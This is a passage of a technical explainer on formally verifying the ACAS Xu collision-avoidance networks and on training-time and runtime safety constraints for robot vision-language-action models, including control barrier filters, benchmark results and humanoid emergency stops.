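y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Property 8 concerns consistency. The previous advisory was "weak left", the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, and the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. The network must either continue with "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict". The input range is

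0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200,

and the condition is

min(y_clear, y_weak left) ≤ min(y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

### How a solver looks for a counterexample

A solver checks a property by searching for a counterexample. For property 3, that is an input within the stated range for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole range, including untested inputs.

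The search is possible because these networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input consistent with that choice breaks the property. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear. The difficulty is that 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

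A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x and calculates

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the smallest and largest value of each unit separately. h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, so the upper bound on y is 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it adds two maximum values that cannot occur together.

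The solver can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into one case where h₁ is on and another where it is off.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| h₁ on, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| h₁ off, −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y is at most 1, so a single split proves the property. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the solver would have found the counterexample x = 1.

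Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each with three statements, at least one of which must be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can calculate 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. With n clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum of these outputs can reach n, so a program that could verify any network could also solve any such puzzle. No known method solves all NP-complete problems in polynomial time, though nobody has proved that none exists. The result concerns the hardest possible networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

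### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It stores two values for each unit, one before the ReLU and one after, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

The two-unit network shows how this can avoid splitting altogether. Suppose we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

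1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, which puts the output outside its range.
2. It raises y to 0.5. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it also raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The value of h₁ before the ReLU is still 0, so Reluplex raises that to 0.5 as well.
4. That value has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The value of h₂ before the ReLU becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex had to split some units into separate on and off cases. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough, because the tighter bounds that resulted fixed all the others as on or off. Reluplex solved all eight simple test properties within a limit of four hours each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

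These were the results for the ten main properties:

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 | No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and head-on | 42 | Proved for all |
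| 4 | No "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is close ahead, flying the same way | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | One particular advisory throughout a region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7 | No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" in the situation described above | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, which shows that a counterexample can also mean that the engineers wrote the wrong property.

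Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advice. At one of five test points, Reluplex found that changing each input by up to 0.05 could change the advice, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. This property, called local robustness, is now the one usually checked for image networks, because nobody can describe "a picture of a cat" as a set of inequalities.

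### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The best current tools rely on better bounds than the simple intervals above. In linear bound propagation, the solver encloses each unit between straight lines and keeps track of how the lines depend on the input. If z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. For the two-unit network this gives

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, so y ≤ 1.

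The x terms cancel, and the solver gets the exact maximum without splitting. Interval bounds gave 2 because they did not account for both units depending on the same x.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves build up from layer to layer, and the final bound may still be too loose. The solver then uses branch-and-bound:

1. It calculates bounds on the output for the whole input range.
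2. If the bounds prove the property, it stops. If it comes across an input that breaks the property, it reports that input.
3. Otherwise, it splits the problem by dividing an input range in two or by fixing a unit as on or off.
4. It repeats the process for each part until it has dealt with all of them or runs out of time.

Graphics processors can work on many parts at once. Dividing the input ranges suits ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, whereas solvers for image networks usually split on the units. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and it uses the on-or-off conditions from earlier splits when it calculates new bounds.

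### What solvers can verify now

Researchers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2026, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47, of which at least 35 concern property 2. They also settled the five cases on which Reluplex had timed out. Reluplex took about 110 hours for its 41 proofs of property 1, while α,β-CROWN now solves many of the ACAS Xu problems in about two seconds each.

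The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table gives the winner's results for several kinds of network.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
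| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, and the winner still proved every property. The transformers are much smaller than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets, had removed the easy problems from them, so the percentages understate how often a solver would succeed on ordinary images. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 answers were counterexamples,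 so no tool proved any property.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence because hardly any of the problems have known counterexamples, so a wrongly reported proof would probably go unnoticed. The judges rejected ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

The image results also cover much less than the ACAS Xu results. A robustness proof for VGG16 applies only to one photograph and small changes to its pixels, whereas a proof of Property 3 covers every situation in a region of the sky. So far, most proofs this broad are for networks with few inputs.

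The proof doesn't slow down the network or change its advice, but training a network specially so that solvers can verify it can reduce its accuracy. In one set of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard network classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66 per cent robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Repeating the ACAS Xu proofs after retraining is now a minor burden, since checking all 186 problems takes at most six hours.

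### What the property leaves out

A proof of property 3 rules out an absurd answer, but an aircraft first warned at 1,800 feet would probably be too late to avoid the intruder by turning. The slowest approach that the property covers has a closing speed of 1,940 feet per second, so from that distance the two aircraft meet in 0.93 seconds. Even a strong turn begun immediately would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time.

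The inequalities also cover only one side of head-on. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes an intruder that flies slightly to one side of head-on but not one that flies equally far to the other. An engineer would need a second property to cover the mirror-image case.

A less obvious problem arises because sensors are imperfect. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu considers several possible positions of the intruder and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score. Suppose there are two equally likely positions, and leave out the weak turns:

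| | Clear of conflict | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at position A | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Intruder at position B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score at either position, so the network satisfies property 3 at both. But it has the lowest average score across the two positions, so the system would report that the way is clear.

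Engineers could answer these objections by writing properties that start the head-on range several miles away, add the mirror image, and include the averaging. Averaging is linear, so a solver can treat several copies of the network and the average as one larger network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that use a network more than once. Verifying several copies together is harder, however. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove properties of two copies side by side only for small networks.

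The new language also lets engineers state relations between different inputs, such as monotonicity, where a larger input must never produce a smaller output. Four tools found counterexamples to every problem in a set of 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu. The organisers do not describe the individual problems, so it is unclear how many of the counterexamples would matter in flight.

A property requiring the network to agree with the table everywhere would fail, because the large network of Julian and colleagues chose a different advisory at about 2 per cent of the table's own grid points. These disagreements are not all faults, since in some simulated encounters the networks avoided a near-collision that the table did not. The table only approximates good advice, and even a network that matched it perfectly would not prevent every near-collision.

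### Advice that is correct at each step

ACAS Xu issues new advice every second, and keeping the aircraft apart depends on the whole sequence. A network that satisfies a version of property 3 starting at a much greater distance could still alternate between "strong left" and "strong right", because each advisory satisfies the property on its own. At 300 metres per second, ten seconds of steady strong turning moves an aircraft about 770 metres sideways, but ten seconds of alternating turns moves it only about 80 metres.

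Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their method with earlier work on which regions of the sky are safe. Closed-loop verification fills it by analysing the network together with the movement of both aircraft. One approach calculates the reachable set forwards from the start of an encounter. Another works backwards from collisions to find which situations could lead to them.

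*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards, rounding each situation to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, and found the compressed networks unsafe. In one encounter in the paper, the intruder is 4,208 feet away and almost directly behind at second 60, and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 16 seconds. The networks advise a weak right turn nine times in a row and then a strong right turn. By second 71, the intruder is 1,787 feet away, with five seconds left before vertical separation is lost. All of this advice would satisfy a property that only ruled out "clear of conflict".

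This result means that proving 130 properties of the networks was not enough to establish that the system avoids collisions. It is consistent with the 2017 proofs, which were about individual network outputs.

Engineers can also prove that a set of safe states is invariant, so one proof covers an unlimited number of steps. The cersyve benchmark at VNN-COMP combines the controller, the machine's movement and the safety limits in a single network. The solver must show that every state in the proposed safe set is followed by a state that is also in the set. Induction then extends the result to all later steps, as it did for the robot arm's braking manoeuvres. The winning tool proved invariance in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six. These systems have only two to six state variables, and their designers know how the systems move. A proof for ACAS Xu would also need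 an assumption about the intruder's behaviour, such as a maximum rate of turn.

Proofs about a controller also depend on the model of the machine's movement. In another benchmark, the winner decided all 80 problems about the stability of a drone controller. These problems model the drone's movement with a small network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate. If no closed-loop proof is available, a runtime monitor like the one on the X-62A can still take over from the network.

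### Rounding and mistakes by the solver

The proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but an aircraft computer rounds each intermediate result. For example, if a computer that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds the result down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001. A proof that the exact sum never exceeds 1,000.9 would be correct, but the computer could still output 1,001. Real computers keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a network adds thousands of products, and different hardware may add them in a different order.

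Solvers also round, which can make a proof wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the result but don't guarantee that it is correct.

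Rounding has also complicated the scoring of VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only when a small tolerance was allowed, so in principle the judges could have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. In 2026 the judges ran every counterexample through the same reference software, and a counterexample overruled another tool's proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance. This makes the scoring consistent, but the reference software also rounds, as Ladner and colleagues point out.

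A simple way to allow for rounding error is to prove slightly more than necessary. If rounding can change a score by at most 0.001, an engineer can require the best advisory to win by more than 0.002. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error, which some tools now build into their calculations. PyRAT, which decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) verifies the program that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of the idealised mathematics. It also provides 912 pieces of code with known answers for testing such verifiers.

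Solvers also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2026 the judges rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. For ACAS Xu, three tools agreed on all 186 problems, which is reasonable evidence against such errors, though the tools share some methods and could make the same mistake.

A stronger remedy is to have the solver write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and proved it sound. In the two-unit example with h₁ on, a counterexample would need y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5, which together give the impossible result 1 > 1.5. A checker can confirm such a contradiction in exact arithmetic for every case in the proof, without trusting the solver.

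## Constraints on general-purpose robots in training and in operation

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so an engineer can write down the range of situations that a proof must cover. That range is much harder to write down for a robot that works from camera images and spoken requests. Many such robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns images and a task in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The model outputs a short series of movements, often about half a second's worth, before it processes the next image.

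Researchers limit general-purpose robots in two main ways. SafeVLA changes the training so that the model breaks safety rules less often. AEGIS leaves the model unchanged and corrects the robot's movements during operation.

### A price on violations during training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a household robot in simulated homes. They wrote five safety rules, and each violation costs 1 point:

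- The robot must not get stuck or collide repeatedly in tight corners.
- It must not hit things that it saw earlier but that are now out of view.
- It must not damage fragile objects near the one it is handling.
- It must not knock down precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- It must not touch dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the network parameters θ that earn the most reward. Zhang and colleagues add a limit b on the expected cost:

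maximise J_r(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to J_c(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ b.

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. Each rule can have its own cost and limit. Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process.

Training cannot easily enforce the limit directly, so the team uses a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price λ per violation:

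min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_r(θ) + λ(J_c(θ) − b).

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 with 12 violations per run, and a second earns 9 with 2 violations. With a penalty of 0.05 per violation, the first scores 10 − (12 × 0.05) = 9.4 and the second scores 8.9, so training favours the first. With a penalty of 0.2, the scores are 7.6 and 8.6, so training favours the second.

The training program finds the penalty weight λ by trial and error, adding 0.035 × (J_c − b) to it after each round. The weight therefore rises while the robot exceeds the limit b and falls once the robot is below it. This worked better than any fixed weight the team tried. J_c usually fell below the limit within about a million steps, out of 15 to 25 million.

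The table compares SafeVLA with the same starting model trained only for task success, and with a version trained with violations subtracted from the reward. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed and the average number of violations per run, in homes the robot had not seen in training.

| Task | Task reward only | Violations subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
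| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, violations fell by 84 per cent and success rose by about 3 percentage points. In scenes where the task was practically impossible, the model trained for success alone kept colliding with things, so it averaged 72 violations per run, while SafeVLA averaged 2.2.

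This is still only a guarantee on average, and the limit is loose. The team set it at 20 per cent of the success-only model's violations, which is about 2.3 per run when the task is to find an object. On the hardest task, a robot that meets its limit still breaks a rule about eight times per run. All violations have the same weight, so bumping into a wall counts as much as touching a lit stove. None of the five rules is specifically about people.

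The limit also applies only to conditions like those in training. When the team changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test homes, violations in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 3.2 per run, above the limit of 2.3. The choice of training scenes had an even larger effect. A model trained with the same method in simple single rooms, without the planned hazards, averaged 5.0 violations and completed 64.5 per cent of tasks. The team ran the pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and published videos, but no violation counts.

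*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on expected cost tend to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It trains a second network to estimate the region of states from which the robot can still avoid a violation. The policy learns to do the task inside that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this cut the cost by 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The second network can be wrong, so this is a measured improvement rather than a worst-case guarantee.

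### Deriving a filter from a safe distance

AEGIS uses a control barrier function, like the one that limits an arm's speed near a person. Here h(x) is the gap between the gripper and an obstacle when the robot is in state x, so the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The gap may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

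To see why this prevents a collision, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (h e^(αt)) = (dh/dt + αh) e^(αt) ≥ 0.

The product h(t)e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and a gap that starts positive stays positive. The safe set is therefore invariant whatever action the model outputs, as long as the filter can always find an allowed one.

For a robot moving straight at a fixed obstacle, dh/dt is minus the approach speed, so the rule caps that speed at αh. With α = 2 per second, the cap is 1 metre per second when h is 0.5 metres and 0.2 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres.

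| Gap | Speed cap with α = 2 per second | Speed cap with α = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

Many actions may satisfy the rule, and the filter chooses the one nearest to the model's proposal:

minimise |u − u_model|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Let u be the gripper's velocity and n a vector of length 1 that points away from the obstacle, so that dh/dt = n·u. If the proposal already satisfies the rule, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle:

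u = u_model + (−αh − n·u_model) n.

Suppose the gap is 0.1 metres, α is 2 per second, and the model's output would move the gripper towards a milk carton at 0.6 metres per second and sideways at 0.3 metres per second. The filter adds 0.4 metres per second away from the carton. The gripper then approaches at 0.2 metres per second and keeps its full sideways speed, so it can slide past the carton, whereas a plain stop would have ended the movement.

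The filter interferes less when α is larger, because the robot can get closer before it has to slow down. But a real filter checks only at intervals. AEGIS uses α = 10 per second and checks 20 times a second, so a gripper at the speed cap covers at most half the gap before the next check. With α above 20 per second, the gripper could cross the whole gap between two checks.

### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO test

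The filter needs to know where the obstacle is, but a VLA model works from images and does not output a map. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, therefore put several steps in front of the filter:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reads the task and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds that object in the image.
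3. Depth cameras provide points on its surface, and the software encloses them in the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched sphere.
4. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The filter calculates h from a plane that separates the two.

The VLA model needs no retraining, and the filter calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the object and the gripper.

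To test this, they built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated manipulation tasks in which objects are rarely in the robot's way. They chose 16 tasks and made two versions of each, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle across the robot's path. They ran each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. A run counts as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre.

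The VLA model, π0.5, avoided collisions in only 17.1 per cent of runs when it could move and rotate the gripper freely. AEGIS raised this to 68.9 per cent. It also raised task success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way to the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the robot into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may then behave erratically.

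AEGIS still had collisions in 31 per cent of runs because the proof's assumptions often failed. Hu and colleagues blame wrong object names, inaccurate positions and a clean-up step that removes too many measured points. This step discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements, but it can also cut off a real handle or corner, leaving part of the object outside the ellipsoid. The team also tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, but reports the results only as a video.

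### The rest of the arm

AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid adds one inequality to the same calculation, and the filter looks for the nearest command that satisfies all five.

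Protecting the wrist and forearm, with everything else unchanged, reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO from 31.3 to 25.2 per cent of runs. The robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 21.9 per cent of runs, compared with 1.5 per cent without a filter. The filter therefore turned many collisions into unfinished tasks, which is usually the better outcome.

Better sensing would prevent some of the remaining collisions, but not all. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, the robot still disturbed the obstacle in 14.4 per cent of runs. One likely reason is that the filter did not protect the elbow and upper arm. Another is that the filter has to predict how the forearm will move when it commands the gripper. An arm with seven joints can make the same gripper movement in many ways, so the prediction can be wrong.

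Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their filter divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation,

∇²h = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The solution resembles a rubber sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. It gives one smooth function h for all obstacles, whatever their shape, so nobody has to choose the most dangerous object or fit an ellipsoid around it. The filter applies the speed rule to hundreds of points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so that the surface between the points is also safe. When the robot picks something up, the filter adds points on that object.

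Wilkinson and colleagues compared their filter with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. They ran both with somewhat different rules for counting collisions and successes, and told AEGIS which object was the obstacle.

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, without held objects | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held objects | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

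Even with the right object identified, AEGIS had collisions in 27 per cent of runs, which suggests that misidentification was not its main problem. The new, stricter filter cut collisions by two-thirds. Most of this gain came from protecting held objects, and little from protecting the rest of the arm. However, the new filter also left more tasks unfinished, and the share of runs that were both successful and free of collisions did not differ from AEGIS's by more than the statistical error.

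### Moving obstacles and impossible demands

When an obstacle moves, its own speed also shrinks the gap. If it approaches at speed w, the robot's approach speed v has to satisfy

v + w ≤ αh.

Suppose a hand is 0.5 metres from the arm and approaching at 1.6 metres per second, and α is 2 per second. The rule requires v ≤ −0.6, so the arm has to back away at at least 0.6 metres per second. If the hand were 0.1 metres away, the arm would have to back away at 1.4 metres per second or more, which may be faster than its motors allow.

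The constraints can also conflict. If a shelf is 0.1 metres behind the arm, the same rule limits its retreat to 0.2 metres per second. With the hand at 0.5 metres, no speed satisfies both constraints, so the calculation has no solution and the proof no longer applies.

A less visible problem is that the derivation assumed the robot can change its velocity instantly, which a robot with weak brakes cannot do. With α = 10 per second, a robot may still approach at 1 metre per second when the gap is only 0.1 metres. If it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though it obeyed the rule until it began braking. At 0.2 metres per second, it would stop in less than a centimetre. Designers can fix this by including the braking distance in the function, for example with h = gap − v²/(2a), as with the arm on the rail.

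Filters differ in what they do when no action satisfies all the constraints. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter carries out the VLA model's original action and records the event, so the robot loses its protection when it most needs it. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) triggers an emergency stop. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose that the robot first make a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance. If that is not enough, it reverses to the last position where it had a safe action, then has the model generate a larger set of proposals, and finally calls a human operator. They also want developers to report how often a robot uses these responses, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but does no useful work.

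Outdated information about an obstacle's position is also dangerous when the obstacle moves. AEGIS locates the obstacle only at the start of a run. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter updates the obstacle's position four times a second by tracking a patch of pixels. In tests where the obstacle moved 30 centimetres, this reduced collisions from 30.3 to 22.4 per cent of runs. Perfect knowledge of the obstacle's shape and movement would have reduced them to 18.4 per cent.

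Park and colleagues track every movable object at each step. When obstacles moved into the robot's way, the collision rate averaged about 27 per cent across their four groups of tasks, compared with 71 per cent for a filter that located the obstacle only at the start.

The obstacles in these tests were poor substitutes for a person reaching across a table. Agarwal and Raghunathan's moved at 5 centimetres per second, about one-thirtieth of walking speed, and Park and colleagues deliberately made theirs slower than the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested a small physical arm, moving the obstacle by hand. The arm touched it in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

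Wilkinson and colleagues ran the most relevant hardware test. A person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace of a full-sized arm while it moved a banana into a bowl, and h stayed positive throughout. The calculations had to be fast. With 1-centimetre cells across the whole workspace, each update took 262 milliseconds, long enough for a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second to travel 42 centimetres. The team cut this to 8.5 milliseconds by using 1-centimetre cells only around the task and 3-centimetre cells in most other places. They acknowledge that a fast enough obstacle would still defeat the filter, because the map would lag behind it or the arm could not get out of the way. They showed that the method can work on a real arm, but did not measure a collision rate, so it is unclear how often the method fails.

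### Safe movements in a harmful task

None of these filters checks whether the task itself is a good idea. If someone asks a robot to pour drain cleaner into a drinking glass, it can do so without touching any obstacle, so the gap h stays positive and the filter does not intervene. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes a related distinction between whether an industrial robot's movement is physically safe and whether anyone authorised it.

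Distinguishing obstacles from tasks is also a practical problem. A robot has to touch something to be useful, so every filter needs an exception for the target. AEGIS treats one object as an obstacle and ignores everything else on the table. Wilkinson and colleagues identify the target from the task description and erase the area around it from the map, which could also erase a person's fingers if they are there.

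Park and colleagues get the target from inside the VLA model. They found that a small part of the network reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach, so their filter exempts that object and avoids all others. If the signal is unclear, the filter exempts nothing. This method is fast and works well in the tests, but the protection depends on the model it is supposed to limit. If the model mistakes a knife for a spoon and reaches for it, the filter is likely to exempt the knife.

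Training can include rules based on what an object is, as well as rules based on distance. SafeVLA's ban on touching dangerous equipment, for example, requires no distance measurements. But the ban applies regardless of the instruction, so a robot that learned it perfectly would not turn off a stove that someone had left on, even if told to. Zhang and colleagues leave rules that adapt to the instruction for future work, and they expect deployed robots to need physical protection in addition to training.

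The two methods could be combined, since a filter can correct a model that already makes fewer dangerous proposals. Zhong and colleagues suggest another way to lose less performance. Their VLA model and other planners propose 8 or 16 series of movements, and a filter removes the unsafe ones. A learned component then picks the most promising of the rest, so it can never select a movement that the filter has rejected. In 600 simulated runs, the task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the filter alone. However, repeated proposals carry the risk that Wan and colleagues identified for runtime monitors.

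### Robots that fall when the power is cut

All the methods so far eventually rely on the robot being able to stand still. An arm bolted to a table can do this with its brakes on and its power off. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so it falls if someone presses an ordinary emergency stop, which cuts the power.

In a simple model, the robot is a weight on top of a stiff leg. A small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(l/g) seconds, where l is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With l at 0.9 metres, that is every 0.3 seconds. A robot that leans by 3 degrees when the power goes off will be at 45 degrees about a second later. Locking the joints does not help, because a rigid body also falls when its weight is beyond its feet. If the joints go limp, the robot collapses even sooner.

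The fall can be more dangerous than the movement that the stop was meant to prevent. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, it releases

60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules.

This is almost a thousand times the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact with a hand. A person would absorb only part of the energy, but might also be trapped underneath.

Freezing in mid-step is no solution either. In the same model, a robot that moves at speed v can come to rest without another step only if the point

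x + v√(l/g)

lies over its feet, where x is the position of its centre of mass. At 1 metre per second this point is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. If the front of the foot is only 15 centimetres ahead, the robot has to take another step to stop. It could stop on the spot from about 0.5 metres per second. A safe stop therefore depends on the robot's speed and stance, and it may need free floor in front of it.

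IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. They have very different consequences for a humanoid:

| Stop | What the humanoid does | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0: cut the power immediately | Falls | Nothing on the robot, but people must be out of falling range |
| Category 1: stop under control, then cut the power | Steps to a halt, then sits, kneels or lies down | Balance control, sensors, motors and battery until it is down |
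| Category 2: stop under control and keep the power on | Stands and balances | The same equipment for as long as it stands |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 1 suits a humanoid better because the robot can sit down before it switches off, but it makes the balance controller part of the safety function. On many humanoids that controller is a trained network. Unlike the fenced arm, the humanoid then relies on its controller to stop safely after something has already gone wrong.

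Designers can reduce this dependence by making the robot easier to stop. A wide wheeled base or a low crouch makes a fall less likely, and a lower walking speed shortens its stopping distance. A separate, simpler balance controller could serve as the fallback, though it would also need working motors and sensors. Since any of these can fail, a cautious design also has to keep people away from where the robot could fall on them or make a fall less harmful.

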